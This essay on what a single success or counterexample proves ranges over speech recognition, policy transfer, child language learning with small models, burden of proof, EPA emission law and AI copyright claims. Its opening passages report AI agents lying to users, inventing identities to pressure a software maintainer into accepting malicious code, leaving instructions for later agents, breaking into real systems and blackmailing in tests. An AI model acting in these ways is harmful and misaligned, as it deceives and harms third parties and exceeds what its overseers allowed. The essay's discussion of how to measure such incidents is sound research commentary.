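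This addresses the objection that researchers had contrived the scenarios, but not the selection bias, since people post screenshots when an agent lies to them, not when it does its job. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a rate because they have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed and didn't. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over the period, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. They take this as a sign that more discussion doesn't fully explain the increase, though the cause could be more people using agents rather than a greater tendency among agents to scheme.

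AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The institute left the internet connection open and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the worst of these, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%, and the other involved an OpenAI model.

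Even that percentage needs careful interpretation, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine such runs are weaker evidence about the underlying rate than nine independent runs would be. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere and claims only that it was "possible, sustained, and new", which seems about right for the evidence it had.

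A rate also depends on what you divide by. After three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and a fourth that turned up later, Anthropic (2026) scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is less than one in a hundred million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic repeatedly ran a simulation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These rates are compatible with the tiny one because they come from a situation that researchers picked because something had already gone wrong in it, while the tiny one comes from a huge and mostly uneventful archive.

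*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, reports failure rates as well as individual failures. The researchers openly search for striking failures, and once they find one, they fix the scenario and run it 20 times with each model. The repeated runs show whether the failure recurs, but not how often real users will create such a situation. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates, since they adjusted the scenarios to the particular models they were working with. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would have about a 12% chance of completing all twenty without misbehaving.

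For the same reason, a test that finds no instance of a behavior doesn't refute a demonstration of it elsewhere. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instance of it. That is evidence that sabotage was rare in the situations they set up, but it can't show that sabotage never happens. A single confirmed case elsewhere wouldn't show that they had made a mistake.

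Counting misaligned answers also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which answers qualify. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model answers several times, varying the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as statements of unpopular taste in art, and a judge still marked about 5% of its coherent answers as misaligned. So a 5% rate after training on sinister material may not show that the material had any effect.

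Selecting which runs to report can make a model look better as well as worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model stopped attacking a real company's systems when it realized they were real. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. From the first run alone, a reader might have concluded that the model behaves well once it understands what it is doing.

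## When a success in one setting tells us about another

The university's speech program refutes the claim that nobody can build an accurate program without customers' calls. But a hospital that wants a program for doctors' dictation needs to know whether the university's method would work there too. Transfer is this step from success in one setting to expected success in another. It can fail because of a relevant difference, which is a difference in domain, scale or incentives that could stop the method from working in the new setting.

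### Domain, scale and incentives

Two settings differ in domain when their tasks or subject matter differ. We can test whether the difference matters by listing what the success relied on and checking whether the new domain has each item. The university relied on volunteers who read sentences aloud. It could do the same in French, but not in an unwritten language. The hospital is an intermediate case because most volunteers can read drug names aloud, but few pronounce them as doctors do.

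A difference in scale matters if something the success used would run out, or get worse, when people needed much more of it. The test is to scale up everything the success used to the size of the new setting and ask where the extra would come from. In the second half of the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young children to small or ordinary classes, and those in the small classes learned more. The experiment was too small to use up the supply of good teachers. When California began cutting class sizes in the early grades across the whole state in 1996, it needed many thousands of extra teachers and classrooms almost at once. Schools hired people without full qualifications and gave up rooms they had used for other things, and the gains were disappointing.

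Incentives differ when people in the new setting would gain less from doing the same thing, often because others are doing it too. Suppose 4,000 drivers reach a bridge at 8 every morning, and the bridge carries 2,000 cars an hour, so the last driver crosses at 10. One commuter leaves home two hours early, crosses at 6 without waiting, and recommends this to everybody. If all 4,000 take the advice, the last one still waits two hours, and any one of them would now do better to leave later and cross at 8. The commuter avoided the traffic only because the others left at their usual time. The test is whether each person in the new setting would still gain if everyone there did the same thing. The same test applies to a safeguard that one AI company can maintain while its rivals do without it.

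### What "it works somewhere" leaves out

Bill Clinton once said that "nearly every problem has been solved by someone, somewhere", and that the challenge was to find what works and scale it up. An essay from Nesta, a British innovation charity, argues that the remark misleads as much as it encourages. The writer had seen many apparently proven models fail elsewhere, usually because nobody had looked closely enough at what made them work.

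In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that even an excellent randomized trial shows only that a treatment worked for some of the people in the trial. That makes the trial an existence proof. It supports the claim that "it works somewhere", but a government wants to know that "it will work for us".

A cause usually needs other conditions in place to produce its effect. Striking a match, for example, lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around. Cartwright calls such conditions support factors. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), she argues that a policy's success in one place is evidence that it will succeed in another only if we also have evidence that it can play the same causal role in both places, and that at least some people in the second place have a complete set of the support factors it needs.

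One of Cartwright's examples is a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that aimed to reduce malnutrition among young children, partly by teaching their mothers how to feed them. When Bangladesh adopted a similar program, its children gained little, because in many households the father did the shopping and the paternal grandmother decided who ate what. Cartwright argues that the program had worked in Tamil Nadu by teaching whoever controlled the food. If she is right, it might also have worked in Bangladesh if it had taught the people who controlled the food there.

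Nobody in Tamil Nadu had any reason to list "mothers control the food" among the program's ingredients. Many hidden inputs are support factors like this one, which people overlook because they were already present. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, therefore advise policymakers to ask what evidence they need, and what it must be evidence of, before looking for past successes.

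A government can adapt a program to make up for a missing support factor. But as Apolitical, a website for public servants, points out, the more people change a program to suit a new place, the less the old evidence applies to it. With enough changes, it may become a new program that nobody has tested.

### Comparing mechanisms

To check for support factors, you need to know a good deal about the new setting. But if you know enough to be sure the method will work there, you no longer need the old success as evidence, and with less knowledge you can't tell whether the old success applies. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* proposes a solution, and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the book with research on language models in mind.

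Steel proposes comparing the mechanisms in the two settings, but only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from a mold that grows on peanuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. To find out which animal is the better guide to people, toxicologists could compare how the three species process the poison, without having to understand the whole human liver. They could focus on how much of the poison binds to DNA, because differences at earlier steps matter only if they change that amount. In that comparison, people appeared closer to rats than to mice.

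The method depends on knowing the mechanism and where it tends to vary. Toxicologists have learned this about livers from decades of work on many mammals. Nobody understands schools or labor markets nearly as well, and critics doubt that the method often helps there. AI is a mixed case because engineers can repeat a model's training with a single change, which nobody can do with a country, but they often can't explain how the finished model produces its answers.

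### Successes under worse conditions

A success is more likely to carry over to a new setting if the first setting was harder. In 1975, the political scientist Harry Eckstein recommended that researchers look for "least likely" cases, in which a theory has the worst chance of holding. If the theory holds even there, it probably holds elsewhere. Levy calls this the Sinatra inference in *Case Studies*, after Frank Sinatra's song about making it in New York.

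Bent Flyvbjerg, who wrote a well-known defense of case studies, describes a clinic that wanted to know whether solvents were damaging workers' brains. The clinic picked one workplace that followed every rule on cleanliness and air quality, rather than a sample of all the local companies that used solvents. It did so because if workers there had brain damage, workers in more careless places probably did too.

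Success in one setting is only weak evidence of success in another where conditions are worse. A speech program that works in a quiet office may be useless for calls from a busy kitchen, though one that works in the kitchen should also work in the office.

The shortcut works only if the first setting was at least as hard in every way that matters. Emergency calls are noisier than doctors' dictation, but the dictation has rarer words, so success at one doesn't establish success at the other. Deciding which case is harder also takes judgment, and Hertog calls the grounds for such choices in the older literature "relatively hazy". John Gerring, another writer on case studies, defends Eckstein's idea only in part. It works best when a theory makes firm predictions, and few social science theories do. Still, *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* treats these cases as a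 possible exception to the common view that nobody can generalize from a single case.

### Whether children need inborn grammar

In the thirteenth century, the emperor Frederick II reportedly had children raised without hearing any language, to find out which one they knew from birth. Linguists now ask whether children are born with knowledge about grammar in general.

Take the sentence "The dog that is barking is hungry." To make it a question, English speakers move the main verb, the second "is," to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child could easily guess that the first "is" moves, which would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules give the right result for "The dog is hungry," and sentences that would tell them apart are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of less than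 one in a thousand in speech to children. Yet by about four and a half, children consistently use the correct rule. Noam Chomsky concluded that they must be born with something that steers them toward it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It rests on a necessity claim, that nobody could learn such rules from what children hear without inborn knowledge specific to language.

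*Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) notes that the argument's weak point is that it is very hard to tell what a learner could work out from what children hear. Researchers can try to find out using language models, which start without a grammar and whose training text they can control word by word.

In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) explain when a model's success at learning a rule would apply to children. They call anything that makes successful learning more likely an advantage, whether it is innate or comes from the environment. To test whether a learner needs an advantage A to acquire a rule, researchers remove A and see whether the model still learns the rule. If it does, the rule is learnable without A, at least by that model. If the model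 also had no other advantage over a child, a child could probably learn the rule without A too.

Such a model is a least likely case. It has never seen a dog or talked to a parent, so its success is more convincing if it learns the rule anyway. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might fail for lack of a parent rather than for lack of inborn grammar. Warstadt and Bowman therefore expect to learn more from successes than from failures, since it is much easier to remove a model's advantages than to give it everything a child has.

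Ordinary language models learn from far more text than a child hears. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words before puberty. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 200 billion, which Warstadt and Bowman equate to 20,000 years of human experience. GPT-3's command of grammar refutes the claim that every kind of learner needs inborn grammar, but it does not show that a child could learn without it, because two thousand times as much text may contain plenty of the rare sentences that decide between the two rules. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which also describes a successful model as an "existence proof", adds that the training text of large models probably includes linguistics textbooks that discuss these examples.

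Even a model with no unfair advantage would show only that children don't need the inborn knowledge. They might still have it. Warstadt and Bowman point out that someone born with crucial knowledge has a head start on someone who has to learn it.

### Models that read no more than a child hears

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the annual BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, with a separate track for 10 million. Wilcox and colleagues, who helped run it, report that some of the best models in the first year scored within a few percentage points of people on grammar tests.

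The first two contests limited the number of words but not how often a model could go over them, whereas children hear most sentences once. The organizers argued that people can return to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that they gave no justification for treating this as equivalent to rereading. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, say that models in the 2024 contest did better with more passes. This is one reason the third contest capped the total at the equivalent of ten passes, which is still more than a child gets. The early models also read only English, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a track for other languages.

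Yang and colleagues tested the disputed rules directly. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, and about three quarters of it was transcribed speech. In one version they first took out the sentences that would directly settle the rules. The test presents pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is right if it finds the grammatical one more probable, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the results, in percent:

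| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Five-word program, 10 million words | GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which "is" moves in a question | 55.7 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 78.7 |
| Limits on "who" and "what" questions | 68.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Who "herself" can refer to | 52.8 | 65.1 | 45.3 | 77.5 |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 43.6 |

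A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, including GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The five-word program uses only statistics about short runs of words.

Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores as a challenge to the claim that inborn grammar is the only possible route, though they add that children learn more efficiently. Bazin and colleagues reply that no model trained on a child's share of words has consistently reached human level, which they put at about 90%, so none has refuted Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues seem to be right about the question rule. A model that picks the correct question 56% of the time hasn't learned the rule the way a five-year-old has, and more text did not help. The five-word program, which can't represent the structure of a long sentence, did better, so local word patterns alone can produce a score in this range. Yang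 and colleagues have a stronger case on "who" and "what" questions, where the transformer clearly beat the five-word program.

None of this shows that inborn grammar is necessary either, as Bazin and colleagues say. The models had no conversation partners or visual input, though the lack of visual input probably isn't the whole explanation, because blind children learn language too.

The results also raise a problem for Warstadt and Bowman's method, which assumes that researchers can tell a handicap from an advantage. At every size that Yang and colleagues compared, the transformers did better on "wanna" without the direct evidence, even though removing it should have made learning harder. Some psychologists think that young children's limited memory helps them learn grammar, in which case a model's excellent memory could be a handicap.

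Bazin and colleagues found that training the models on speech addressed to children rather than Wikipedia made no consistent difference, which is one more sign that the models learn differently from children. This is a serious problem for using the models to explain how children learn. It matters much less to the necessity claim, because any successful learner without an unfair advantage would refute that claim, however it learned.

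### The human brain

People who think AI could get by on far less data and electricity often point to the human brain. It is generally intelligent, learns language from fewer than 100 million words, and runs on about 20 watts. In *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, Chopra compares this with about 700 watts for one H100, a chip used to train language models, and with gigawatt-hours for training one frontier model. Over twenty years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. An H100 running continuously uses that much in seven months, and one gigawatt-hour would power about 285 brains for the same twenty years.

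The brain shows that general intelligence is possible without trillions of words or a power station. Digital computers might still require them, because a brain is not a digital computer. Ruling that out would take a further argument that chips can do what neurons do with similar amounts of data and energy. That may well be true, but the brain's existence doesn't settle it.

The usual reply is that the brain had a hidden input. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps thirty hours, but only after some sixteen years of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, and with a brain shaped by about 600 million years of evolution. OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended AI's energy use with a similar argument, saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*).

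The size of this input depends on how you measure it. Evolution passes its results on mainly through the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The genome is also far too small to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. So a child can't be born with anything like the contents of a trained model, and must learn most of what it knows from experience.

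But a short message can be very hard to find, just as a short password can take years to guess. Evolution probably found a good design for a learner, and it took an enormous number of animals to do so. The reply about evolution therefore does little to explain where a child's vocabulary comes from, but it is a much stronger argument against expecting engineers to come up with an equally good design soon.

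Some people draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, using brains that had to grow from a single cell and run on the food an animal could catch, engineers should be able to produce it too. This treats the brain as a least likely case, which is only partly right because evolution had 600 million years and engineers don't. The argument also faces a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in 2012. Even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard it had been would live on such a planet.

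The brain also gives little guidance on how to build something similar. It is good evidence that a more efficient way of learning exists, but the essayist Gwern lists why neural networks need so much data among the questions that still have no good answer. Yang and colleagues tried three ideas from theories of human learning. They trained one model on nested brackets first, guided another's attention by sentence structure, and had a third use mainly nearby words at first and a wider context later. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the disputed rules.

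Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, and for centuries inventors copied their flapping wings. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane used fixed wings and propellers instead. People could already see birds fly in 1503, so seeing them was no reason to expect an airplane in one century rather than another. Similarly, human brains would exist whether engineers were going to match their efficiency in five years or in two hundred, so the existence of brains favors neither forecast over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1).

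## Who has to prove what after a counterexample

Once the university has built its speech program, the company may say that the university must prove its method would work for a commercial program. The university may answer that the company must prove it wouldn't. Each is trying to put the burden of proof on the other, which is the duty to give reasons or lose the point by default. Who has that duty depends on which point is in dispute.

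### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to bring enough evidence for a court to consider a question, from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge or jury by the end. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge or jury remains undecided. If a customer sues a shop after slipping on its floor, the customer must first produce some evidence that the shop was careless, or the judge can dismiss the case before the shop calls a witness. The customer must then persuade the jury that the shop was probably at fault.

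A presumption is something a court treats as true until somebody produces evidence against it. It combines a fact with a rule. If a clerk testifies that she mailed a letter to the right address, and the rule is that such letters normally arrive, the court presumes that this one arrived. The addressee can then testify that it never came. In American federal civil cases, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so whoever had to persuade the jury at the start still has to.

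The philosopher Douglas Walton applied these ideas to ordinary arguments. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) treats a presumption as a status that a claim has in a dialogue and that shifts a burden of proof to the other side. *Burden of proof, presumption and argumentation* (Walton, 2014) argues that people who study argument can learn a lot from how courts have handled presumptions and burdens of proof.

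*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B wants M not to. If M can't decide, M keeps the money, and B wins without proving anything. Wigmore called A's disadvantage the risk of nonpersuasion and thought it arose wherever one person tries to persuade another. Scholars still disagree about how far the detailed legal methods apply outside a court.

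A minister who is considering the ban on using customers' calls is in M's position. The ban's supporters want the minister to act, so they bear the risk of nonpersuasion about the ban. The company bears that risk for its own claim that nobody can build an accurate program without calls. People who speak of "the" burden of proof tend to treat these two burdens as one. In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, Walton (2010) distinguishes persuading someone that a claim is true from deliberating about what to do, and remarks that there seemed to have been no serious work on how burdens of proof work in deliberation.

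### What the company owes after the university succeeds

Before the university finished, the minister had some reason to presume that an accurate program needed calls, because every one so far had used them. The reason was weak, since developers copy one another, but the doubters had no evidence that calls were unnecessary.

The university has the burden of production first. It has to show that its program is accurate, that the training recordings contained no customers' calls, and that the company's claim was meant to cover programs like this one. If it can, the presumption that nobody can do without customers' calls ends, because that presumption is about every case and one sound counterexample defeats it. A court can go on presuming that letters arrive after one has gone missing, because that presumption is only about what usually happens.

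If the company still believes that the university's success has no bearing on its own product, it has to name a relevant difference and give evidence that the difference matters. The university can't reasonably be expected to prove that no difference matters, because any two projects differ in thousands of ways. The company has to show only that one difference matters, and it has the evidence, since the calls are on its computers.

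Anyone who points to a difference also has to show that it matters. If the company says its callers are harder to understand than volunteers, it could run the university's program on 1,000 of its own calls and publish the error rate. If the program gets 25 words in 100 wrong, the university has to respond, perhaps by recording more volunteers in noisy streets.

Judge Sentelle (2013) went through similar steps in *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a dispute about incinerators that burn sewage sludge. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base its emission limits on the cleanest incinerators in use. It selected incinerators by their pollution-control equipment, assuming that equipment largely determines emissions. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, pointed to cleaner incinerators that the EPA had not selected.

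One was in Palo Alto, which reported that keeping mercury out of its sewage had brought its mercury emissions far below the EPA's limit. Palo Alto didn't send the supporting documents the EPA had asked for, so Sentelle agreed that the EPA could disregard its report. But the EPA had also collected state records, which showed that, for some pollutants, some incinerators emitted less than the ones it had selected. Its lawyers replied in court that those incinerators had similar equipment. Sentelle pointed out that the EPA had not given this reason when it made the rule. The reason also weakened the EPA's case, because if incinerators with similar equipment have different emissions, something besides equipment probably matters. He told the EPA to support its assumption with evidence, "not mere assertions", or explain why the cleaner incinerators didn't undermine it.

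Sentelle left the existing limits in force in the meantime. A flaw in the reasons for a rule does not by itself justify a different rule, and this also applies to the ban on using calls. The university has removed one objection to the ban, but the ban's supporters still have to persuade the minister that other companies could do what the university did, and that the gain in privacy would be worth the cost to those companies.

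A counterexample therefore leaves questions for both sides. Whoever offers it should be able to answer these:

- What did the case achieve, and by what success criterion?
- How do we know that the supposedly necessary thing was absent, and what else did the case depend on?
- How many others tried, and what happened to them?
- What did it cost, and who paid?
- If the case is supposed to support a rule, whom would the rule cover, and what happens to those who can't comply?

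Whoever made the claim of necessity has a different set:

- Is the case genuine, and if not, which requirement does it fail?
- Which version of the claim do you still hold, and what would refute it?
- What difference stops the success from carrying over, and what is the evidence that it matters?
- Have you tried to do without the thing yourself?
- Does what remains of the claim still support your policy?

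"We don't know" can be an honest answer to any of these questions. A university's counterexample is still valid even if the university can't say how many other teams tried and gave up.

### How sure the minister needs to be

Suppose the minister thinks there is a probability p that the ban is feasible, meaning that the companies it covers could comply and still make acceptable programs. If it is feasible, it brings a net benefit B, which is the value of the added privacy minus the cost of finding other recordings. If it isn't, it causes a loss C, perhaps because companies withdraw their programs. The expected gain from the ban is

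pB − (1 − p)C.

This is more than zero, and the ban is worth imposing, when

p > C / (B + C).

The p in this formula is not the probability that anybody can do without calls. The university has already shown that somebody can. Whether twenty companies could is less certain, so suppose its success raises p from 0.3 to 0.6, which takes a likelihood ratio of 3.5. What the minister should do about it depends on the stakes:

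| Benefit if feasible (B) | Loss if not (C) | Threshold | Expected gain at p = 0.3 | Expected gain at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 0.5 | −$4 million | $2 million |
| $10 million | $30 million | 0.75 | −$18 million | −$6 million |
| $90 million | $10 million | 0.1 | $20 million | $50 million |

The success changes the decision only when the threshold is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the minister can accept everything the university says and still reasonably refuse the ban. With a threshold of 0.1, the minister should have imposed the ban before the university started, and a company that demanded proof of feasibility first was asking for too much.

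The standards of proof in court fit the same pattern. In most civil cases, wrongly deciding for either side is about equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5 and the jury has to find the claim more likely than not. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for a criminal conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91.

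When the stakes are very high, evidence can change what a person believes without changing what they do. Gun-safety instructors tell people to treat every gun as loaded, even one they have just checked. Someone who has checked the gun believes that it is probably empty, but if the formula sets the threshold at 0.99 or more, that belief may not be strong enough to change how they handle it. The formula therefore offers an answer to a problem that the philosopher Petar Bodlović raises for Walton, whose seat-belt example suggests that evidence may not defeat a presumption at all if enough is at stake.

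Bodlović also doubts that presumptions, as Walton describes them, really shift the burden of proof. The speech dispute partly supports this doubt, because the company made a sweeping claim and owed reasons for it from the beginning. The presumption only let the company put off giving those reasons until the university had a program to show.

The minister could also run a trial before deciding on the ban. Suppose a trial with a few companies would settle whether the ban is feasible, and the minister would impose the ban only if the trial succeeded. With the figures in the middle row of the table, this option is worth 0.6 × $10 million, or $6 million, at p = 0.6, before the costs of the trial and the delay. At p = 0.3 it was worth only $3 million. So the university's success doubles what the minister should be willing to pay for a trial, even though it doesn't justify the ban itself.

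### New boilers and old ones

The US Clean Air Act specifies how many successes are enough to support a requirement. Section 112 covers hazardous pollutants, such as mercury, from boilers, kilns and other "sources". The EPA sorts these sources into categories and sets limits for each, and Congress set the minimum strictness of those limits. According to the text on govinfo, the limit for a new source must be at least as strict as what is "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source". For existing sources, the minimum is the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the EPA has data. In categories with fewer than 30 sources, it is the average of the best five.

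In a hypothetical category of 50 boilers, the cleanest six (12%) emit 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 11 units of mercury. A new boiler may emit at most 1 unit, the cleanest boiler's level, and an existing one at most 5, the average of the six. If the cleanest boiler gets down to 0.1, the limit for new boilers falls from 1 to 0.1, but the limit for existing ones falls only from 5 to 4.85. In *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to EPA rules, noted that the limit on hydrogen chloride had become 100 times stricter because the EPA decided that a different boiler was the best performer.

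That case was about which boilers count as new. U.S. Sugar began building a $65 million boiler in Florida in 2016 to burn sugarcane pulp, and when it was completed in 2019 it met the strictest standards then in force. The EPA proposed stricter ones in 2020 and classed the boiler as new, which would have cost the company tens of millions of dollars in alterations. The D.C. Circuit ruled that a boiler is new only if construction begins after the EPA first proposes the standard in question, partly because altering an old boiler to meet a standard is harder than building a new one to meet it. The EPA itself had said in an earlier rule that making old plants meet modern standards could be "draconian" or even impossible.

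This is also why one success can be enough for new boilers but not for old ones. A company that hasn't started building can copy the design of the cleanest boiler, so p is high. If it finds that it can't meet the limit, it has lost only its plans, so C is fairly low. The owner of an old boiler has to work with the existing design, site and pipes, and may have to close the plant if the alterations fail. That makes p lower and C higher, so it makes sense to ask for more successes. Even so, Congress did not wait for most old boilers to succeed, and the 12% rule lets a small minority set the minimum for everyone else.

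The minimum for new sources depends heavily on the word "similar". In permitting individual plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (2012) defines a similar source as one with comparable emissions and a design and capacity close enough that the same technology could control both. This definition is a legal test of whether a difference between sources is relevant. The EPA faced this kind of question when it regulated sewage sludge incinerators. It first proposed that every new incinerator match the best one of a cleaner design, but then set separate limits for the two designs in use, as Sentelle recounts.

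Williams (1999) considered what "achieved" means in *Sierra Club v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, which dealt with nearly the same words in a parallel section on waste incinerators. The EPA had taken the highest emissions from any test of an incinerator with the best technology in use, added 10% and rounded up. Williams thought there might be a good reason for some of this. The best incinerator should be able to meet a standard that it supposedly achieves already, so "achieved in practice" should mean achieved under the worst conditions anyone can reasonably foresee. But the EPA had not explained why it looked at other incinerators when Congress had referred to a single best one, and the court sent the rule back for an explanation. In the same sense, a speech program that gets 6 words in 100 wrong in one test under good conditions has not achieved that rate in practice.

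The EPA also tried to count only successes that others could copy. It left the best pollution controls out of its ranking of large brick kilns after manufacturers objected that many kilns couldn't install them, some for lack of a sewer connection. The D.C. Circuit threw out the resulting standards in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) because "achieved" refers to what the best kilns actually do, not what every kiln can do. The EPA had also argued that some kilns had low emissions only because they were near clean clay, which is impractical to transport far, but the judges replied that an achievement doesn't have to be deliberate.

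One judge took the opposite view of such luck in a separate opinion in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*, arguing that the word "control" suggests active steps to reduce emissions. This seems half right as an argument about existence proofs. A kiln with clean clay refutes the claim that no kiln can emit so little, but it gives the owner of a kiln beside a dirty clay pit no reason to expect the same result.

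Williams, who also sat on the D.C. Circuit panel in 2007, recognized that a minimum based on what the best plants have achieved may be impossible or ruinously expensive for plants in worse circumstances. He suggested dividing the plants into more subcategories, so that each plant is held only to what similar plants have achieved. The EPA would then have to argue for the relevant differences when it draws up the categories. That is fairer than excusing individual plants after they fail, for much the same reason that it is fairer for the speech company to narrow its claim before the next test than after it.

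### Whether the burden of proof is only a matter of values

People can argue about who should have the burden of proof without learning anything about the world. Supporters of the precautionary principle often put it on whoever wants to introduce a risky technology. Max More, a philosopher who favors rapid technological progress, proposed a "proactionary principle" that puts it on whoever wants to restrict one. No experiment could show which side is right, so each may seem to be only restating its values.

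This is true of B and C, which depend on how much people care about the privacy of their calls compared with good speech programs. No number of successful programs can settle that. But people's values don't affect whether the university's recordings contained customers' calls, or what the program's error rate is on calls to the emergency services. Even someone who would oppose the ban in any circumstances has to admit that the company's original claim was false.

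The threshold also helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts that the success raised p from 0.3 to 0.6. People who think the harm from an infeasible ban would be less than about 0.43 times the benefit of a feasible one were already in favor. Those who think it would be more than 1.5 times the benefit are still against it. Only the people in between should change their minds. If the two outer groups still disagree, they should argue about what privacy is worth rather than about the university's program.

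In practice, people's values also affect their estimates of p, because someone who dislikes the ban tends to think it infeasible. The minister can guard against this by asking both sides to state their estimate of p, and what result would change it, before any trial begins.

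## Data: training without unlicensed text

OpenAI made its claim about copyrighted material in written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. The committee had asked about options for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI (2024) replied that copyright now covers "virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of software code and government documents, so nobody could train the leading models of the day without copyrighted material. It added that training only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might make "an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet people's needs.

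People usually hear this as part of an argument about the law:

1. Copyright covers nearly everything that people write.
2. So nobody can train a leading model without copyrighted material.
3. So the law should let developers train on copyrighted material without asking its owners.

In its evidence, OpenAI said it believed that copyright law already allowed training, and it did not ask for a change in the law. It also described how website owners could block its crawler and its deals with publishers such as the Associated Press.

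In 2025, OpenAI asked the British government for a broad copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text). The government was consulting on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a license in every case, creating the broad exception, or creating an exception that copyright owners could opt out of. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) called the broad exception "necessary" for AI innovation and investment in Britain. OpenAI also suggested conditions, such as using only lawfully obtained copies and taking reasonable steps to stop models from reproducing protected works.

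In this response, submitted in February 2025, OpenAI's case no longer depended on anything being impossible. OpenAI argued that investors and researchers would go to countries with looser rules. It also warned that if opting out were easy, most copyrighted data might become unavailable, and only the richest companies, which already have a lot of data, could get what they needed to train advanced models. Because this is a claim of practical necessity, and implies that a few companies could manage without the exception, a single model trained on permitted text can't refute it. The best-known counterexample to OpenAI's earlier claim came out some months after the response, so it did not prompt the change in argument.

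### "Copyrighted" and "unlicensed"

Answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, are copyrighted but licensed. Anyone may reuse an answer if they credit the writer and share any adapted version on the same terms.

In its evidence, OpenAI compares using copyrighted material only with using very old books and drawings, and leaves out text of this kind. But several items on OpenAI's own list are available with permission or don't need it. Programmers publish a lot of code under open licenses, the British Parliament licenses the record of its debates for reuse, and documents written by US federal employees aren't under copyright in the United States.

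The argument about the law depends on both meanings. The second step is most plausible as a claim about copyrighted text, since nearly all recent writing is under copyright. The conclusion requires a claim about unlicensed text, because developers who can get enough text with permission don't need a law that lets them use text without it. A good model trained on openly licensed text would not refute the second step as a claim about copyrighted text, but that claim would no longer support the conclusion.

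Refuting what OpenAI literally wrote would be much harder, because someone would have to train a leading model only on public-domain text, which nobody holds a copyright in.

### The Common Pile

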